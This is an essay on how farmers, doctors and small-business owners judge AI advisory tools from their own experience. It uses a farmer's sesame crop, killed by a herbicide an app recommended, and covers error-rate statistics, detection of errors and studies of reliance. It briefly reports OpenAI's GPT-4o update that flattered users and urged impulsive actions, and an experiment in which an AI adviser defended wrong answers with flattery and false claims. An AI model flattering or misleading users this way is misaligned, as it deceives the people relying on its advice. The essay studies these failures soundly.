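# Judging AI advisory tools from personal experience, and what vendors and deployers owe their users

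## Who judges AI advisory tools by experience, and what do they see?

An AI advisory tool is an AI system that recommends what to do and leaves the decision and the action to a person. Farmers ask such tools which pest is eating a crop and what to spray on it. Doctors ask what the current guidelines recommend, and owners of small firms ask about prices, contracts and tax. These users seldom have a measured error rate, so they decide how much to trust a tool by how its past answers turned out, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred of them. How well that works depends on both statistics and psychology, and agricultural economists have seen a similar problem in how farmers adopt new seeds and chemicals.

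In the summer of 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in the Chinese province of Anhui, lost 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame seedlings after trusting an AI app and spraying the wrong herbicide. The fullest account is *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Litchi News story republished by the Phoenix portal (凤凰网). The reporter read through Wu's chat record. Wu had started using the app about a year earlier and half doubted it at first. But he asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise, the answers seemed thorough, and in time he did whatever it recommended. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* adds that he had stopped checking the answers against anything else because the early ones had helped him on the farm.

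On 10 July Wu asked the app about weeds in his rice paddy, then about clearing weeds and insects from his sesame in one go, then said he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a complete plan for aerial spraying. It listed two herbicides, haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole field. The next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds.

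Fomesafen kills broadleaved weeds, and farmers use it mainly in soybean, which tolerates it. Sesame is also a broadleaved plant. Agricultural technicians told Litchi News that growers of some other crops use fomesafen too, but only by aiming it at the weeds, and that spraying it over an entire field would certainly kill the crop. Wu's last message included the detail that made fomesafen most dangerous, which was that his drone would spray the whole field.

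The farmer lost about 10 hectares of sesame, worth an estimated 150,000 yuan according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop*. Some English-language accounts greatly overstate the size of the field. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 Chinese mu, which is about 25 acres.

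The app company's customer service replied that its AI has no knowledge base of its own and assembles its answers from public information on the internet. Staff logged Wu's loss and said they would look into which site the advice came from, but Litchi News had heard nothing more when it published. According to *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, neither the product nor the model has been publicly confirmed. Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI output may contain errors and that users should verify it. Wu had never noticed the warning, and he said a single reminder in the plan itself would have stopped him.

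When Wu demanded an explanation, the app named fomesafen as the cause. This is weaker evidence than the technicians' verdict, because being told that a crop died right after spraying gives a chatbot a strong hint. Still, it suggests that the app could have provided this information before he sprayed, but didn't in response to his first question.

### The people and the numbers involved

Wu is a practitioner: the farmer, clinician or business owner who uses the advice at work. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the tool. A deployer is the organisation that puts it in front of practitioners, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic system or a cooperative that offers its members a chatbot. With a consumer app like Wu's, the vendor and the deployer are usually the same company. (The AI Incident Database uses the word more loosely, and lists Wu himself among those who deployed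 the system.)

Wu's evidence about the app was his personal sample, the answers he had received and could remember. He lacked a base rate, which is the number of errors a tool makes out of a large, defined set of uses, such as eight wrong answers in 1,000 questions about herbicides. A description like "highly accurate" is not a base rate. The set of cases used to compute the rate is its reference class, and the choice of class can matter as much as the number of errors. An error rate over all farming questions, most of them routine, could be very low and still give Wu little information about spraying herbicides on sesame from a drone. Nobody outside the company can look up either error rate while the product remains unidentified.

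His personal sample had the same defect on a smaller scale. According to the published accounts, his earlier questions were mostly about timing and fertiliser, and the one that ruined him was a different kind of question. Even if a tool answers one kind of question correctly every week for a year, its error rate on that kind could still be several per cent.

Any published error rate also depends on a decision about what counts as one error. The technicians faulted a single ingredient in Wu's plan. A grader who marked each of the plan's four chemicals separately might score it at 75%, but the field would still be dead.

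### How many people are in Wu's position

On farms, a typical advisory tool is a chat app on a phone. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) describes a Kenyan farmer who speaks to one in Kikuyu, photographs her maize leaves, and gets a diagnosis of fall armyworm and a recommendation to spray. McKinsey's *Global Farmer Insights*, a survey of 5,500 farmers between April and July 2026, found that 17% use generative AI for farm-related tasks.

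The figure for clinics is far higher, though much of that use is paperwork. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. A smaller share, 39%, use it to summarise research and standards of care, the use closest to advice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*, a news story on the same survey. The 1,692 physicians surveyed chose to take part, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, so doctors interested in AI may be over-represented.

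Owners of small firms often consult a general chatbot on whatever comes up, such as a supplier's contract, a job advertisement or whether to raise prices. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among all American businesses at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Dror Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey by number of employees up to August, and shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms using AI, compared with more than a third of the largest. These figures cover AI in any business function, so they don't show how many owners act on its advice.

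### Why some answers teach more than others

A practitioner learns about a tool only through ground-truth feedback, which means finding out, after acting on an answer, whether it was correct. Wu got this feedback overnight about fomesafen, but he may never have got it about most of his other questions.

The economic terms "experience good" and "credence good" fit this difference. Buyers discover the quality of an experience good, such as a loaf from a new bakery, by using it. They cannot reliably judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. When a garage replaces a part and the car runs, for example, the owner still does not know whether the old part needed replacing. Fertiliser is also a credence good, since a farmer can hardly tell whether a poor crop is due to weak fertiliser or dry weather. Phillip Nelson described experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni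 added credence goods in 1973.

Whether users can judge an advisory tool's answer from experience depends on the question. Herbicide advice is like the loaf of bread, at least when it is badly wrong, because the user can see the crop die. Advice on a sowing date is like the car repair. If the app had told Wu to sow ten days too late, he would have harvested somewhat less, but weather also affects the harvest, and he had no second field sown on the right date to compare. He would probably have counted that answer as good, so some of the answers that satisfied him that year may have been wrong. The detection rate is the share of a tool's errors that the user ever recognises as errors. For Wu, it was presumably close to 100% for crop-killing sprays and might have been close to zero for timing.

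Clinics and small firms get the same mixture of clear and unclear feedback. A doctor who relies on an AI summary of a guideline sees whether the patient improves, but that can happen or not for many reasons, and some patients never come back. An owner who takes a chatbot's advice on pricing sees the month's sales but not what they would have been at the other price. A letter from the tax office can make a wrong answer on tax very clear, but it may arrive two years later, after the owner has asked the same tool a hundred other questions.

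### What the vendor can see and the practitioner cannot

A vendor that keeps logs has a record of every question and answer, and can sort them by crop, region or type of question. If an error occurs once in a thousand herbicide questions, most farmers won't encounter it, but a vendor that handles a million such questions will have about a thousand examples in its logs. The vendor can also test the tool on questions that experts have already answered, and count its errors. It also knows when it changed the model behind the app. Users may not notice such a change, and so may not realize that some of their experience was with a different system.

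Vendors don't necessarily read their logs. When Litchi News contacted the company, its staff had not yet found out which source had led the app to recommend fomesafen. The logs also record only what the tool recommended. The vendor learns whether the farmer sprayed, and what the field looked like a week later, only if somebody reports it. Wu went back to the app to complain, so his chat record contains both the recipe and the result, but a farmer who loses a twentieth of a harvest to badly timed fertiliser doesn't report it.

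Practitioners, by contrast, see very few cases, but they see the outcomes and know things about the soil, the patient or the customer that never went into the chat window. That knowledge can change how useful a correct answer is. Pethe's Kenyan farmer got an armyworm diagnosis that a vendor's test would mark as right, but she could not afford the recommended treatment, so she would still have the pest.

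Deployers stand between users and vendors, and some could see more than either. A hospital can compare a tool's suggestions with the test results that later appear in its records. Testing a tool on a site's own cases against known correct answers is called local validation, and a farming cooperative could do something similar across its members' fields. Someone who downloads a consumer app, as Wu apparently did, has no such organisation between them and the vendor.

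### Too much trust and too little

Unlike Wu, who trusted too much, many farmers lean toward distrust. When Purdue University asked 400 American producers in June 2026 about the main benefit of AI or data-driven tools, 52% saw no meaningful benefit, according to its *High Input-Cost Concerns Continue to Weigh on Farmer Sentiment* (2026). In McKinsey's survey, only 6% named generative AI or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while 56% counted agronomists among their top influences.

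Farmers may use a tool regularly and still distrust it. Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* covers a poll of 166 producers, of whom 48% used AI tools at least weekly and 24% trusted the tools' recommendations fully or somewhat. Even if everyone who trusted the recommendations was a weekly user, half of the weekly users did not trust them. The sample is small, but the 24-point gap is much wider than the six or seven points of error either way that a random sample of that size would have.

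None of these figures proves a misjudgement. Distrust is a mistake only if the tool does better than whatever the farmer would otherwise rely on, and the three surveys measured attitudes and habits, not accuracy. The alternatives vary widely from place to place. An American farmer can turn to an extension service, a public or non-profit body that tests practices and shares the results through local advisers. In India, Pethe reports, government advisers reach about 10% of farm households, and much of the remaining advice comes from dealers who earn money on the products they recommend. Kenya has roughly one public adviser for every 5,000 farmers. For a farmer whose only alternative is a dealer or no adviser at all, giving up on an imperfect app could easily be a worse mistake than relying on it.

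It is also harder to notice. Wu found out within a day that his trust was misplaced. A farmer who drops a useful tool after one poor answer gets no further answers that could correct the impression. The result is a somewhat smaller harvest, which the weather could explain just as well.

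## How many uses does it take to learn a tool's error rate?

Wu had about a year of mostly satisfactory answers behind him when he asked about the sesame. Part of what that year could have taught him is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose he asked one question a day, and the app gave ruinous advice once in every 500 answers. (Both figures are invented.)

The error rate p here is 1/500, or 0.002, so the chance that a single answer is sound is 1 − p, or 0.998. If the answers are independent, these chances multiply, and the chance of n sound answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 365 answers, that is about 48%. So if 1,000 farmers use the app daily, about 480 of them get through the year without a ruinous answer, and their records look exactly like those of people using a perfect tool. Only about 26 would still have a clean record after five years, but few people wait that long before deciding whether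 to trust an app.

A clinician who has had 30 good answers from a tool is in a similar position. If the tool errs 2% of the time, the chance of that record is 0.98^30, or about 55%. This table gives the chance of seeing no error at all for tools of different quality:

| Tool's error rate | 10 answers | 30 answers | 100 answers | 365 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
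| 1 in 50 | 82% | 55% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 98% | 94% | 82% | 48% |

Small samples can also make a tool look worse than it is. A clinician with 30 answers cannot observe the true error rate of 2%, because a single error is already 3.3% and two are 6.7%. About a third of such clinicians see one error, and about one in eight see two or more, which makes the tool look at least three times as bad as it is. Two colleagues could therefore use the same tool with equal care and honestly disagree about it. These figures assume that users recognise every error. In practice users miss some, so their records show fewer errors than the tool made.

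### The rule of three

The same calculation can be used in reverse to find which error rates are still plausible after n answers without an error. By convention, statisticians discard any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, therefore solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

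This is the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to a 1981 paper by Thomas Louis and a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 30 answers with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%, and after 365 it is about 0.8%, or one in 120. A tool that answers a question a day for a year without error could still give advice that ruins a field every four months on average.

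In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

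Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and they also apply it within subgroups such as one sex or age band, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Applied to Wu, this is sobering. If ten of his 365 questions were about herbicides, his record on herbicides has an n of 10, and the upper limit is 26%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, because it is slightly too high for small samples.)

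The rule of three gives an upper limit, which people can mistake for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a new contrast dye for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper limit at 1.8%, but the old dye is known to harm 0.15% of patients, and few doctors would expect a new one to be ten times worse. When they combined a prior belief based on the old dye with the results from the 167 patients, the upper limit fell to 0.11%. The limit depends on how much weight the old dye deserves, but it stayed below 0.4% for every weight they tried. Likewise, someone who knows that similar advisory tools err about 2% of the time has no reason to expect either the rule's 10% or zero after 30 answers without an error.

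### Telling two tools apart

Choosing between tools takes far more cases than judging one of them. Suppose one tool errs 2% of the time and another 4%, and a clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of graded answers per tool is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these error rates n is about 1,140. At one question a day, that is more than three years with each tool, and somebody has to check every answer.

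With 30 answers from each tool, the better one makes fewer errors only about half the time. The two tie in 31% of cases, and the worse one makes fewer errors in 18%.

Asking both tools the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for any tool and their difficulty cancels out in the comparison. In the best case, where the weaker tool repeats all the better tool's errors and makes twice as many in total, roughly 385 questions would be enough. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that a similar paired comparison would need 969 questions to detect a three-point difference in test scores. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

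Professionals run into the same limit. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put 61 patient questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and again in August 2026. Two urologists rated 53 of the first answers (87%) and 57 of the second (93%) fully accurate. The improvement came from four questions, all of which went from less than fully accurate to fully accurate. If the two versions were equally good, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight. Passing the usual 5% threshold would take at least six changes, all in the same direction.

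Published rankings can be just as fragile when the gaps are small. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each about one percentage point, were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and question-by-question data might have confirmed some of these gaps.

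### Why a hundred answers count for fewer

The formulas so far treat every answer as an independent draw, but real questions come in related groups. A farmer may ask ten times in one spring about the same patch of yellowing wheat, and if the tool has diagnosed the problem correctly once, the other nine good answers add little evidence about its error rate.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much a sample shrinks for this reason. *GYROval* (2026) gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of answers in a clump and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 100 answers without errors come in clumps of ten and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 100 answers are then worth about 18 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate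 rises from 3% to about 15%.

Related questions provide less information than unrelated ones. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the margin grew by only 10%. The effective size of a practitioner's sample therefore depends on how repetitive the questions are, and hardly anyone keeps track of that.

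Kish's formula corrects for clustering within a sample, but it cannot make up for cases missing from it. A farmer who has used an app for only one dry summer has learned almost nothing about its advice on fungal disease in a wet one. A doctor with mostly young patients has hardly tested a tool on drug interactions in the very old.

People also tend to start with easy questions, often ones they can already answer. This is a sensible way to catch a hopeless tool, but it can make a mediocre one look better than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether OpenAI's consumer health tool could tell how urgently a patient needs care. It correctly handled classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, which are probably the first ones a doctor would try. But in 52% of all the emergencies it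 recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Clinicians wrote the cases, so the error rate among real patients may differ. The 960 responses are also not independent, because they come from 60 cases presented in 16 variations.

Errors can also cluster on the same questions across different tools. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports how 34 models did on a set of clinical questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error, and on one of them 33 of the 34 did. A doctor who never faces those questions could use almost any of the models and see few dangerous errors, while a doctor who does face them would get little protection from asking a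 second chatbot.

### What an average hides

A vendor's figure comes from a much larger sample, but it can hide the same problem. Here is an invented example of a farming app that errs 2% of the time:

| Type of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and fertiliser | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Common pests | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Spraying an uncommon crop | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

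The vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. A farmer who asks 30 random questions from this mix has a 55% chance of never asking about spraying an uncommon crop. But if a bad spray costs as much as Wu's did, those seven answers account for nearly all the money lost.

A model can have excellent average accuracy while consistently missing a rare but aggressive type of cancer. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification, a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two AI models that read chest X-rays never detected a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. The most accurate model overall caught 95% of cases of atelectasis (airless lung tissue), but it also flagged 68% of the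 patients who didn't have it.

A tool's average error rate can also make it look worse than it is on the cases that matter most. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026), physicians graded a symptom checker on 770 simulated cases. It got about 16% of them wrong, but it underrated the urgency of only 28 of the 406 urgent cases (6.9%). Even with 406 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 4.6% to 9.8%. The tool missed its target, which required the whole interval to be below 5%.

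### When the model changes

A personal sample also goes out of date when a vendor replaces the model behind a tool. Average accuracy usually improves, but some answers that used to be right become wrong, which researchers call negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a model that correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. On one programming test, every new version they studied failed at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved. These were fairly small models, and minor updates to newer ones may do less damage. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that only 2.3% of judgements got worse between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash when the models rated search results using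 a simple prompt. At that rate, about eight of a farmer's 365 good answers would turn bad after the update, though some of the bad ones would also improve.

How well a tool's past results predict its later answers seems to depend on the questions. In Ekenci and Altan's study, none of the 53 accurate answers got worse in 20 months. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, chose cases that specialists dispute and got much less stable results. When they repeated 12 cases after 11 months, ChatGPT changed 4 of its answers, Copilot 5 and Gemini 7. Some changes moved towards the medical guidelines and others moved away. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so updates may not explain every change.

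Users may not hear about an update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It was the fifth major update to the model in about a year.

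A tool can get worse even when the model stays the same. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning, and told it to keep its answers short. Users complained, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and that the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems. Broader tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had cut one score by 3%. By Miller's arithmetic, one user would need about a thousand graded tasks to detect a drop of that size. Complaints from many users still led Anthropic to the faults.

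Published error rates can become outdated in the same way. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their AI models. None published enough information for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one it tested. All nine use version labels, but only two publicly list which version each general product name currently refers to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

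### What a small sample can show

Ten answers are enough to expose a bad tool. If a tool gets a third of its answers wrong, the chance of ten good answers in a row is (2/3)^10, which is under 2%. So someone with ten good answers to reasonably varied questions can be fairly sure the tool doesn't err that often.

Errors are more informative than successes. Suppose a vendor advertises an error rate of 2% and a clinician finds three errors in the first ten answers. A 2% tool would make three or more errors in ten answers less than one time in 1,000, so either the figure is wrong or it describes cases unlike the clinician's. One error in ten is much weaker evidence, because a 2% tool makes at least one about 18% of the time.

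A few well-chosen cases can also reveal a failure that an average over thousands of cases hides. A clinic could test one of the chest X-ray models on three images in which a radiologist has found a pneumothorax. Either of the two models with the blind spot would miss all three, while a model that detects 80% of such cases would do so less than 1% of the time.

People sometimes notice a large change before it shows up in measurements. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company's tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine.

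## Do people notice when AI advice is wrong?

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that users recognise every wrong answer. One multiplication shows how much difference it makes when they don't:

observed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a clinician notices 20% of its errors. Over 200 uses, the tool makes about 10 errors and the clinician notices about 2, so the tool seems to be wrong 1% of the time. About 13% of clinicians in this position would notice no errors at all.

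A larger sample doesn't help. After 2,000 uses the clinician would have a more precise estimate of the rate of noticed errors, 1%, but the true rate would still be 5%. After 100 answers with no noticed error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 3%, but if the detection rate is 20%, the limit is 15%. Hardly any users know their detection rate, because they would have to know about the errors they missed. To measure it, someone has to check a random set of answers, including those that looked fine.

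People also notice errors more often on some kinds of question than on others, which can make a tool seem more reliable where it is less so. Suppose a farming app is wrong on 3% of herbicide questions and 8% of questions about sowing dates. The farmer notices 80% of the herbicide errors, because plants die, but only 5% of the sowing errors. The farmer therefore sees error rates of 2.4% and 0.4%, and concludes that the app is six times more reliable on sowing dates, when it is actually wrong about them more than twice as often.

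Users can also count a correct answer as wrong, for example when good advice precedes a poor harvest. If the clinician with 200 answers misjudges 3% of the correct ones this way, that adds nearly 6 imagined errors to the 2 real ones. The tool then seems to err almost 4% of the time. This is close to the true rate only by coincidence, and three quarters of the errors the clinician remembers were good advice.

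### People check what they already doubt

Users mostly check the answers that look odd rather than a random sample, which creates verification bias, a term from medicine. If doctors biopsy only the patients whose first test was positive, nobody discovers the cancers that the test missed, and the test seems to catch a larger share of cancers than it does.

Suppose an app gives a farmer 200 answers and 10 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. The farmer checks only the 20 that look strange and finds 4 errors, missing the 6 among the answers that look fine. The farmer would then estimate the error rate at 2% by assuming the other 180 answers were correct, or at 20% by counting only the checked answers.

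*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention people give to AI advice they agree with. The analysis covered 283 online participants, who each read data about 15 university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted which ones would drop out. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and could change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. When its prediction matched their own, participants spent 54% as long on it as when it didn't.

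To check whether participants read the explanations, the researchers had also hidden an instruction in one of them to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In every case, the AI's prediction matched the participant's first choice.

Skimming an answer you agree with is fairly sensible. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. The other 16% of shared answers would be wrong, and almost nobody examines those. The share of wrong answers is higher if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

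*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI systems. Teams missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. The study also found that the strongest quiz teams were not the best at using AI.

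Wu's app likewise gave him the one-step plan he was hoping for, so he probably saw little reason to check it.

Cited sources and visible inconsistencies make people less likely to rely on wrong AI answers, but explanations alone can make them rely more on right and wrong answers alike, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. A source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Spillner and colleagues saw something similar among participants with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with them and explained its answer in a paragraph of text, they switched to that answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

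Few studies directly measure whether people notice wrong AI advice. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies. All of them look at whether people relied on the AI, but only six look at whether people checked it and two at whether they doubted it. The 20% used above is therefore an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for farmers or owners of small firms.

### Do people learn from an adviser's track record?

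*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people come to distrust an AI that keeps giving bad advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

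Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant gave in. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

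This table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment and participants | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, sure of their answer and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
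| 3: students, sure of their answer and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: online adults with an AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: online adults with a human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. It also used a harder test. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. After four good answers from the adviser, students trusted it enough that 67% gave up their correct answer. Only 21% did so when they had learned that the adviser was wrong four times in a row.

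Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference to how many students it persuaded. The unhelpful adviser persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 97 students in the two groups, the data are also consistent with a real advantage of up to about ten points for the helpful adviser, but not with one close to the 46 points it had with feedback.

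Feedback did not make people fully sceptical either. In the first experiment, students were unsure of the final answer, and 61% adopted the view of an adviser that had just been wrong all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Even students without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed the two equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, the detection rate is an upper limit on what users learn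 from errors, because some errors they notice don't change how much they trust the tool.

Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable in a subject were no better at resisting bad arguments about it. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard did somewhat better.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and everyone got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of people gave in to the AI and 50% to a human. People trusted the AI before it had any track record, so good answers could add little to that trust. After two errors in four, the AI still persuaded 55% of people, about as many as a human who had been right every time. The human advisers were other participants, though, and often argued for answers they didn't understand, so an agronomist or a senior colleague would presumably do better.

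There are several reasons to be careful in applying these results to a farm or clinic:

- The first three experiments used students at one American university. The online adults in the fourth all received feedback, so the result without feedback rests on students alone.
- Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. People with a crop or a patient at stake might take more care.
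- The rules forbade looking anything up. A real user can check a label or call somebody.
- The AI was under orders to defend wrong answers, which it did with flattery and false claims. A tool that errs by accident may argue less hard for its mistakes, or may contradict itself.
- All five conversations took place in one sitting, while practitioners may use the same tool for years.

Most of these suggest that practitioners would do better than the students. But a real tool that is wrong 5% of the time gives its users far fewer errors to learn from than an adviser that is always wrong. Feedback in the experiments was also immediate and certain, whereas practitioners often get feedback late or [blame the wrong cause](#) for a bad result.

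### Rare failures count for too little

Even users who see every result tend to give rare ones too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students in Haifa choose between gambles. Half read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what came up before choosing one to play for real money.

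One of the problems resembles the decision whether to check an AI's advice. Students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Checking every answer with an agronomist is like the small, certain loss, while skipping the check usually does no harm but occasionally does a great deal. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

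The button-pressers had stopped early, after about 15 presses per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples had again under-represented a rare event, this time with a visible effect on behaviour.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, learning from experience instead of from a description shifted choices by 9.7 percentage points toward ignoring rare events. The shift was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, almost disappeared when both were risky, and was larger for rarer events. Small samples of experience were the main cause, but some of the shift remained when the researchers removed sampling error.

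Hertwig and colleagues use the gap to explain why doctors and parents can disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children has probably never seen one. AI advice could divide people in the same way. A farmer who reads that an app gives ruinous advice once in 500 answers may refuse to use it, while a neighbour who has used it for a year without trouble treats the risk as zero. News stories like Wu's might have an even stronger effect than a published rate, since they describe the disaster but leave out how many answers went well.

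*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarises experiments by Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev in which, after a rare event, people acted for the next few choices as if it had become less likely. Their caution then grew, peaked 12 to 15 choices after the event, and faded.

Most of this research uses very simple tasks, as Olschewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*. People choose repeatedly between two options, see numbers, and can't ask why a loss occurred. A farmer, by contrast, can find out why fomesafen killed Wu's sesame, and learns more from that explanation than from hundreds of trials.

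### What happens after a bad answer

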